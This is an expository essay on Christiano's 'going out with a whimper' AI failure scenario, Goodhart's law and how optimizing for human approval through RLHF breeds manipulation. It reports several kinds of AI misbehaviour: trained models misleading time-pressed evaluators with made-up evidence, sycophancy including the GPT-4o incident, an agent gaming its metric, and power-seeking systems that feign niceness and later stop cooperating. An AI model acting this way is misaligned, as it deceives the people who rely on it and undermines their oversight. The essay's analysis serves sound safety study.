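# Manipulation and the weakening of human reasoning in the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

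## What the slow-failure story says

"Going out with a whimper" is a scenario in which humans gradually lose control of society's direction to advanced AI, without a war, a coup or any single day when things go wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then working at OpenAI, described it in March 2019 in Part I of a short essay, *What failure looks like*. In this scenario, machine learning greatly improves the ability of people and institutions to get what they can measure, but doesn't improve their ability to get what they care about as much. Companies, police forces and legislatures pursue measurable targets, and their measurements keep improving while people slowly lose influence over where society is heading. Christiano ends Part I with human reasoning becoming unable to compete with ever-improving manipulation. The essay doesn't make clear whether this causes the failure or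 is only one of its symptoms.

Christiano thought AI failure would probably not look like the familiar picture, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also said that none of his concerns were new. His story assumes that AI improves gradually enough for people to use it across the economy. If progress were very fast, he expected much the same problems to occur inside a single AI lab.

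### The unsolved problem in the background

The essay describes what Christiano took to be the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, even if it is mistaken about what that is. In an earlier post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano considered an assistant that sets out to buy apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them. He counts the assistant as aligned despite the mistake. An aligned assistant would also try to get clearer about what its owner prefers. A misaligned assistant might know that nobody wants apples and buy them anyway because its training rewarded buying apples, in which case telling it more about its owner would not help.

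Christiano did not think this failure was the most likely outcome. He told commenters that in his median case people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, measured by how much of humanity's potential is lost. According to Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), the 2019 story also requires a rather particular kind of failure, in which developers have learned enough to deploy powerful systems that pursue easy-to-measure objectives but not enough to build ones that pursue hard-to-measure objectives, and AI has come to run a very large part of the economy.

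### Bob, Alice and what one can count

Christiano begins with the example of persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice. Someone could try many different appeals and see which ones work, or build a good model of Bob's behavior and use it to search for whatever would get his vote. Both methods rely on a result that is quick and easy to measure.

Now suppose someone wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. That result appears years later, if at all, and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Christiano concludes that the helper can't do this by trial and error. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well, and needs that understanding even to know what to learn from new data.

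The appeals that win Bob over can be honest. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of informing it. An accurate account of Alice's record might win Bob's vote, and so might a well-timed scare. A campaigner who looks only at votes will keep using whichever wins more of them.

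Christiano gives five pairs of goals that divide in the same way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person figure out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Cutting reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Growing wealth on paper | Growing effective control over resources |

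The entries on the left can all serve as proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Proxy optimization is the search for whatever raises the proxy, whether or not it serves the underlying goal. Some proxies are forms of approval, which here means a person's favourable judgement, such as a rating, a vote, a purchase or a reported feeling. Bob's vote and reported life satisfaction are both examples. It is possible to raise approval by changing the person who gives it, without changing anything else in the world.

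People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. He argues that this will amplify habits institutions already have.

### Four institutions

Christiano sketches how this might go in four areas, including business and investing. Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, but eventually most of that profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to affect the world. Eventually their advisors manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact when they haven't.

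In the story, law enforcement reduces complaints and increases the public's reported sense of security. It eventually does this by creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Legislation may also aim at seeming to address real problems, which eventually means undermining people's ability to perceive problems and constructing ever more convincing narratives about where the world is going.

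Some form of manipulation turns up in all four, but it matters more in some than in others. The investors' case depends entirely on it, because without the flattering advisors they would notice that their money was achieving nothing. Extortion needs no false beliefs, and its victims usually understand their situation well. Hiding failures and suppressing complaints fall somewhere in between. Neither requires persuading anyone, but both keep facts out of public discourse, the talk, reporting and argument through which a society notices problems and decides what to do.

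For a while, people cope by recognizing bad proxies, improving them and imposing ad hoc restrictions. As the system grows more complex, this repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning to do directly, so it too is done by trial and error and optimized for some measurable target of its own. Eventually, millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals resist large attempts at reform.

Many ordinary people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and there may be populist pushes for reform, mostly misdirected. A state that seriously slows AI development falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites disagree about whether things are going badly, because people do get richer for a while and the process looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that the world has gone badly wrong.

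### Richer, and perhaps not for long

The economist Robin Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that people end up drastically worse off. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treats AI systems as agents in the economist's sense, meaning paid helpers who know and do things their employers cannot see, and who can collect something extra as a result ("agency rents"). He knew of nothing in the large literature on such relationships to indicate that smarter helpers ruin the people they work for. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch is probably better off with more capable advisers.

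Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano about this for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He replied that AI probably makes people richer in absolute terms, unless conflict breaks out, much as a rising China makes Americans richer. But people lose their *fraction* of influence over the future. Carlier and Davidson said the essay had not made this clear, and that Hanson's interpretation was reasonable without the clarification. They were also not sure why anyone should care about the fraction rather than the total. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so one party's influence comes at another's expense.

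Hanson was not satisfied, and insisted that the essay describes helpers failing their employers rather than a shift in relative wealth. He has a point, at least about the four institutions, since theft, extortion and suppressed complaints do not sound like a society that is doing well. The clarification fits better with the last line of Part I, where current human values survive as one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

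Carlier and Davidson report an objection from Ben Garfinkel, who observes that societies since the industrial revolution have used more proxies and optimized them harder, while life kept getting better. This is decent evidence against a prediction of absolute decline. It is much weaker evidence against a prediction that humans will lose their share of influence, because humans made all the decisions throughout that period.

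Christiano also conceded that Part I is misleading about time. Carl Shulman had pressed him on whether the scenario ends with robot armies, and Christiano agreed that an AI takeover would follow, perhaps within a year or so. The slow part could seem quite brief to an onlooker. He remarked that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's whole output) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048. He focused on this period because he thought it contained the last moments when people could still have done something.

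Christiano does not imagine mass killing during the slow failure. Developers could probably build systems that avoid it, for instance by aiming them at outcomes that people rate as acceptable after watching a video of the results. In his story, the videos still look fine after things have gone wrong, and the facts that would show the problem are too complicated for people to follow.

Clarke points out that if nobody dies, the story counts as an existential catastrophe only if the bad state becomes permanent. About two years after the essay, in the discussion under Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a commenter asked Christiano why people couldn't keep working on alignment and swap in better systems later. He answered that they might keep working and keep failing. He said that change is accelerating, and he found it plausible that massive investment in the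 problem would come only five to ten years before growth exploded. He added that the slow failure might end in something abrupt.

### Part II

Part II, "going out with a bang", describes the abrupt version. Training searches through many possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well too, since scoring well is a good way to get influence, so training could select it without anyone intending to. Christiano calls such systems influence-seeking, though the more common term is power-seeking. They are hard to remove, because if systems are rewarded for seeming nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. At first they make themselves useful. Then, during a war, a cyberattack or some other shock, automated systems fail one after another at a point where society can no longer recover, and the influence-seeking systems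 stop cooperating. This could also happen quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Christiano told Ngo that Part I covers the case where you get what you measure and Part II the case where you don't, and that he expected reality to be a mixture of the two.

### Three claims, two readings

In the closing paragraph of Part I, Christiano makes three claims. Human reasoning can no longer compete with "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception", which keeps improving through trial and error. Human control over the levers of power becomes less and less effective. People finally lose any real ability to influence society's course. He does not spell out what causes what.

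Human reasoning and human control can fail separately. A clear-headed minister might issue a sensible order, only for an automated department to improve its statistics and nothing else. Nobody has fooled the minister, but the minister's orders no longer have their intended effect. Or a city's voters might keep full control of their mayor, police and budget while most of what decides the future happens in an economy of machines that they have no part in. Propaganda might also thoroughly confuse voters whose ballots still decide who governs.

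An earlier passage makes the ambiguity worse. It describes human reasoning becoming "weaker and weaker compared to new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error". This claim is about relative strength and involves no deceit. When Ngo asked what the phrase referred to, Christiano explained that the AI systems understand what they are doing, while people work by trial and error because they do not understand the systems and can only pick the ones that get good results. He said that humans are currently the only ones steering. Once machines can steer too, human reasoning "will lose out in relative terms", even if people benefit enormously.

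Ngo thought this argument was too weak, since one could have written the same warning about engines overtaking human muscle. Christiano replied that he saw no way for physical power to favor some long-term goals over others, but that automated reasoning may serve some goals more easily than others, including those that resemble what people can measure and train for.

The 2019 story can be read in two ways. On the manipulation reading, the problem is that public discourse breaks down. People would notice that their institutions were failing them and fix the problem if AI-driven persuasion did not keep them from seeing it or agreeing about it. On the proxy reading, the problem is that machines pursuing measurable goals gain most of the control over what happens. Manipulation is one way they raise their proxy measures, and people might lose control even if they could still talk to each other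 honestly.

The closing paragraph and the passages about investors and legislators support the manipulation reading, but most of what Christiano said afterwards supports the proxy reading. Some careful readers also understood him that way. Clarke's five-step summary of Part I doesn't mention manipulation, and neither does Rohin Shah's summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, in which human values become less influential relative to the proxies.

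In an exchange under the original essay, Wei Dai raised the possibility that AI-powered "memetic warfare" could leave everyone effectively insane. Christiano, who credits Dai with sharpening the contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth, classed this as a different problem that was not really about intent alignment. Dai objected that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure. The exchange does not settle how much manipulation the essay involves, because memetic warfare could be people using obedient AI against each other, which would be outside the essay's subject. Christiano returned to slow failure in a second story in 2021, which bears more directly on whether honest conversation would have been enough.

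## Why measurable goals outrun the goals people care about

Even if everyone spoke honestly, society could get better at achieving measurable goals than other goals. As with Bob's vote, trial and error needs quick results. A company that wants more people to press a button on its website can show two designs to ten thousand visitors each and know by evening which did better. If it wants customers to be glad in ten years that they bought the product, it has to wait that long to find out. Faster computers let the company test a million buttons instead of two, but they don't shorten that wait.

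Better search therefore widens the gap between the two goals unless pursuing one also advances the other. The company may make progress on both if people press the button because the product is good. But when the goals compete for the same money, staff or attention, the company can detect progress on only one of them, and it may lose the other without anyone deciding to give it up.

### An illustration with a budget of ten

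In an invented example, a clinic has a budget of 10 to divide between visible work x, such as seeing patients quickly, and hidden work y, such as listening to them. The true value of its work is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either kind of work adds less than the one before. The health ministry can measure only √x.

| Visible work x | Hidden work y | Measure √x | True value √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
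| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split gives the highest possible true value, 4.47. If the ministry rewards the measure and the clinic maximizes it, the measure rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but the true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of almost 30 percent. The clinic still reports accurate figures, and patients do see a doctor sooner.

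Much of the loss in value comes from the last unit of visible work. Going from 5 units to 9 lowers value by 0.47. The tenth unit lowers it by another 0.84 and adds only 0.16 to the measure, so a clinic that optimizes the measure only partway does much better than one that optimizes it fully. If a clinic started with 1 unit of visible work, value would at first rise along with the measure, and its managers would have good reason to trust the measure.

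### Paying for one task out of several

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning was common. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests.

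They proved that the opponents could be right, using a model in which a homeowner hires a builder to renovate a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't mind how that effort is split between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job. The job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee.

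The result depends on the two tasks competing. In a more general version, the right reward for the measured task rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes with more effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it increases. The school should reward test scores less if drilling basic skills leaves a teacher less energy for anything else (C₁₂ is positive), and more if drilling makes the harder teaching easier (C₁₂ is negative). Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

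A flat fee works because builders and teachers do some good work without a bonus. An AI system that learned everything it does from a score might have no such habits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI agents and allow for both possibilities. They assume that an agent gives weight λ to its score and weight 1 − λ to its designers' real aims. A quality that nobody evaluates then gets only 1 − λ of the weight it has in those aims, so the agent shifts effort toward the qualities that are evaluated.

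With λ at one half, the clinic would divide its budget 8 to 2 and produce a value of 4.24. An agent that half cares about the hidden work therefore avoids most of the loss. Wang and Huang's proof also compares the agent with an ideal agent, not with having no agent. People could be much better off with a distorted agent than with none, which is close to what Hanson argued about the 2019 story.

Wang and Huang expect evaluation to fall behind as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. With T tools, they count at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, where α is the share of pairs that interact. Suppose every pair interacts and the designers can check five qualities per tool. They would cover 50 of 55 qualities with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools. The count treats every quality as equally important, however, and most of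 the interactions may hardly matter.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) says the social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea first. Campbell warned that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they are tempted to corrupt it.

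Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for lucky errors in the scores. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players.
- **Extremal.** Optimization pushes a measure to values nobody has observed before, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
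- **Causal.** Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises them without anyone learning more.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with aims of their own respond to the measure. In a story about colonial India that may be a legend, the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

Regressional and extremal effects don't require dishonesty, as altering grades does, because they follow from selecting strongly on an imperfect measure. Even the cobra breeders didn't falsify the measure, since the dead cobras they delivered were real.

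How much harm comes from pursuing a measure depends on the measure's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a measure as the goal plus an error and works out what happens to the goal as the measure rises without limit. If both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising too. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, about 80 percent of a very high score comes from the goal. Among the very highest scores, the measure no longer helps tell better from worse, but choosing high scores still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law.

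Optimizing a proxy works out worse when its errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from excellence. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal falls toward zero as the measure rises, though they built the example so that large errors accompany low values of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result when the errors have a heavier tail than the goal. In that case, among the top scores, a higher measure goes with a lower goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Without such studies, we can't tell from the mathematics how often hard optimization of a decent proxy does more harm than good.

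### When an incomplete goal is ruinous

In the clinic example the loss has a limit, because hidden work can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved conditions under which the loss has no such limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's instructions mention only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot keeps improving the attributes its instructions mention. If it ever reaches a resting point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further to improve the ones mentioned.

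Their main theorem has two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then for any level of wellbeing, however low, the robot eventually brings the person below it. This happens whichever incomplete set of attributes is chosen.

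Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, the total benefit rises for a while and then falls below its starting level.

There are two possible solutions. A robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged does only good, but nobody knows how to specify everything it should leave alone. The person can also regularly revise the instructions, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for the person to respond.

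The proof also assumes that the person can observe the true state of the world, which manipulation would prevent. But even a person with perfect information could fail because the robot moves too fast. The theorem therefore supports the proxy reading of the 2019 story if people are too slow to revise the goals, and supports it much less if they can keep up.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) looks at what happens as an agent becomes more capable. An agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, because serious damage takes skill. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and stays there. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. An agent whose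 capability is limited to the right degree produces good results from the same objective.

The word "fixed" matters because people can usually change the objective, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been benign. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about catastrophe in general. A defective proxy doesn't show that a disaster would be permanent, because someone must still explain why people couldn't repair the damage.

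### CompStat

Christiano lists reported crime among the things that are easy to measure, and New York's police have been trying to reduce it for decades. In 1994 the department introduced CompStat, a system of regular meetings at which senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the latest crime figures for their areas. Recorded crime fell sharply, and many other police forces copied the system.

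Some of the fall in recorded crime was false. In *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012), the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman describe their survey of retired senior officers. More than a hundred said that pressure for lower figures had led some commanders and supervisors to manipulate the statistics. In 2013 a committee appointed by the police commissioner found that officers had recorded some crimes as less serious than they were and had taken no report of others. The committee thought this could have appreciably affected certain crime rates.

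Most of the fall in New York's crime figures was real. For *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with records that the police did not control, including health department counts of killings and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that these had fallen steeply too. It is less clear how much CompStat contributed, since crime in New York was already falling before 1994 and also fell in many cities that didn't use it.

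Critics also connect the demand for numbers under CompStat with the growth of street stops. Officers recorded about 685,000 stops in 2011, and in 2013 a federal judge ruled that the department's stop practices violated the Constitution. The crime figures didn't measure the harm to the people stopped. New York therefore had falsified reports, a neglected harm and a large real improvement. The case is a good example of Goodhart's law, but it also shows that a proxy under pressure doesn't have to become worthless.

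### Does AI favor what people can measure?

The argument so far applies to any powerful optimizer. The 2019 story also depends on AI in particular being better at measurable goals. A pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong questioned that assumption later that year.

The critic began with George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimization problems in the late 1940s. When Dantzig tried it on his own diet, the first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. The critic thought this was typical, and that people try new technology on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there, rarely with much harm.

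One reply was that Dantzig's method only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas the systems in Christiano's story act for themselves. Another was that the story concerns a world where AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, which has no real precedent. Dantzig could also tell that 500 gallons of vinegar was a mistake without a measure of a good diet, while the story's harder cases are those where the results still look fine.

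The critic also saw no sign of the failure in 2019, although companies had widely deployed machine learning. A respondent answered that AI's economic effect was still very small, and that worries about biased algorithms were early evidence of the failure, since nobody can measure whether a classifier is fair. This evidence is modest, because unfair classifiers show that people deploy systems whose important qualities they can't measure, but not that society is losing control of its direction.

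The critic's last objection was that AI's abilities might be uneven in many ways, and measurability is only one of them. Deep learning was also better at problems with large datasets, for example, which might favor microeconomics over macroeconomics, where a country has at most a few hundred data points on its output. One could write a disaster story about any such weakness. The respondent answered with a forecast instead of the argument the critic had asked for. He or she expected the other weaknesses to disappear in time and thought difficulty with hard-to-measure goals was the most likely to remain, though AI would eventually overcome that too.

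Another commenter on the original essay thought that the preference for measurable goals was a limitation of the machine learning of the time, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that the preference was not a necessary feature of AI. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works. He added that overcoming the limitation would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

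This reply shifts the question from a system's abilities to its training. A system might fully understand what a good education is and still teach to the test, because the test shaped its behavior. So Christiano could be right about how intelligent systems will behave even if the commenter is right about what they are able to do.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) gives a small example, in which an AI research agent was trying to improve software that sorts items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent found that it could raise its main score by creating ever more groups, until the deeper ones contained a single item each and the hierarchy was useless. The developers noticed, limited the number of levels and added another measure. In 15 further runs, with more than 150 iterations, the agent never satisfied all three of the developers' criteria at once, and the developers concluded that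 the criteria themselves conflicted. Throughout, the agent pursued the metric it had without checking whether it was the right one.

### Proofs and everyday programming

Mathematics with machine-checked proofs is among the most measurable kinds of intellectual work. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof and accept or reject it without human judgment. AI has done very well in this area. An early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean and building on the proofs that passed. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that would have earned a human contestant a silver medal.

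Everyday programming is only partly measurable. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the automated tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of the code that METR's staff reviewed by hand was good enough for the projects to accept without changes. Common problems were missing tests, thin documentation and untidy code.

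The agent ran on a model from early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about newer systems. The comparison is still useful because both judgments were about the same work, and the automated tests alone would have made the agent look much more useful than it was.

The gap between AI's performance on measurable work and on other work may not be growing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the length of tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Models did worse on messier tasks, which are more like everyday work, but they were improving on those at a similar rate. This counts against the view that AI will excel at measurable work and stay mediocre at everything else.

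METR's evidence counts for less against Christiano's own claim, because even its messier tasks had results that someone could score. An expert can look at a finished program and judge it, but nobody can do the same for a person's whole life, or for crimes that never happened. Developers who want AI to pursue goals that depend on such things can have people rate its behavior and train on the ratings, but then they are optimizing for human approval.

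## How optimizing for approval produces manipulation

Optimizing a proxy can produce manipulation when the proxy is someone's approval. The clinic that neglected its hidden work deceived nobody, because the ministry counted only visible work. But an optimizer can raise a person's approval either by doing better work or by manipulating that person. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as misleading people sometimes raises approval and the optimizer keeps whatever behaviour raises it.

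### From a rating to a habit

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that can already write answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the best one or gives each a thumbs up or down. People are too slow and expensive to rate millions of answers, so the developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then repeatedly adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

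Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers about a long report. One is correct but hesitant, and the other is wrong but confident and quotes a statistic that isn't in the report. The rater has no time to look for the statistic and prefers the wrong answer. The reward model is trained on that preference, without information about which answer was true, so it learns to associate confidence and statistics with approval. The language model then produces more of both, including on questions where nobody checks the answers. The process leads to invented statistics even though nobody asked for them and every part of it worked as designed.

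Random mistakes by raters do much less damage than mistakes that many raters share, such as being impressed by an invented statistic. A rater in a good mood also gives too high a score, but the mood won't reliably return when the model writes a similar answer, so training can't build on it.

### The best-rated of a thousand

In a simple invented case, we can calculate how much of a gain in approval is real. An answer's rating is its true quality plus an error, which are independent and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. A developer collects 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. The table gives the chosen answer's average quality and average error, in units of quality's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread).

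| Errors in the ratings | Winner's quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0 |
| Same spread as quality | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Three times the spread | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Three times the spread, with a trade-off | −0.6 | 9.2 |

If quality and rating errors have equal spreads, half of the winner's high rating comes from real quality. The split depends on the squares of the spreads, so when errors have three times the spread of quality, they account for nine tenths of the high rating. Even then, the winner is better than about 85 percent of the answers. Choosing by very poor ratings still improves quality if the rating errors are independent of quality.

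Quality can fall if there is a trade-off between looking good and being good. In the last row, quality and error have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because effort spent on seeming right leaves less for being right. The winner is worse than an average answer. In this model, that happens whenever the correlation is below −(spread of quality ÷ spread of error), which here is −1/3. It can't happen if errors vary no more than quality does.

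Heavy-tailed errors can do harm without any trade-off. Suppose the ratings are perfectly accurate, except that one answer in a thousand happens to use a trick that adds 10 points to its rating. The best-rated of 100 answers has an average quality of about 2.3, because the trick usually doesn't turn up. The best-rated of 1,000 averages only about 1.4, because the larger search finds the trick more often than not. The winner is still better than an average answer, so heavy tails alone waste the benefits of searching but don't make the result worse than not searching.

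Training has a stronger effect than a single selection because the answers selected earlier shape the model that generates new ones. If a selected answer contained a trick, that trick will appear more often in the next batch.

### Evaluators who got worse at their job

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in real people. They trained two small language models with fairly ordinary RLHF and had 45 people check the models' work from before and after this training. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers.

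One version of the reading model was trained with a reward model built from judgements on the same task, and another with a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbots.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
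| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' work barely became more correct in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which helped evaluators notice that it was wrong. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Training also made the programs harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few quick tests. In one case, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

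The made-up evidence counts as manipulation even if the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness. The models then became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore lay in the reward, not the training method.

The evaluators worked under tight time limits. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so people could find these mistakes if they had long enough. The programming result is less direct than the reading result because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators relied on simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest ones. This substitute matched the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators matched each other's.

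### Agreeing with the user

Agreeing with people is a much easier way to please them than inventing evidence. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model affirms what a user believes or does even though this goes against the facts or good judgement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes this more common. They take a user who has stated a false belief, and let g be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. U is the fraction of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. If the developer draws N answers and keeps the best-scoring, the share of answers that endorse the belief changes by

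N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if endorsing answers tend to have high values of U^(N−1). As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks to almost nothing for all but the highest-scoring answers. So what matters under strong optimization is which answers are at the very top.

Suppose one answer in five endorses the false belief, and these answers are spread evenly over the better-scoring half. Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers raises the share of endorsements from 20 to 37.5 percent. Drawing more answers can't raise it above 40 percent, because corrections make up the other 60 percent of the top half. The share would keep growing if endorsements were concentrated nearer the top.

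Light and heavy optimization can therefore work in opposite directions. If corrections earn higher scores on average but a few flattering answers earn the highest scores, light optimization would reduce sycophancy and heavy optimization would increase it. Optimization also has very little to amplify if the model would almost never endorse the false belief to begin with. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the raters. If people favor answers that agree with them, the reward model will too. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the models optimized for those scores then drifted toward agreement.

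In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations looked fine, and users who tried the new version in a small comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have supported their concern, and it released the new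 version based on the favorable results. The company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum.

The episode follows the 2019 story closely up to this point, with a quick measure overriding a judgement that nobody could quantify. It then departs from the story, because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice and one company could undo it in about a day. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday.

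### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that telling people what they already believe changes their judgement. They first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

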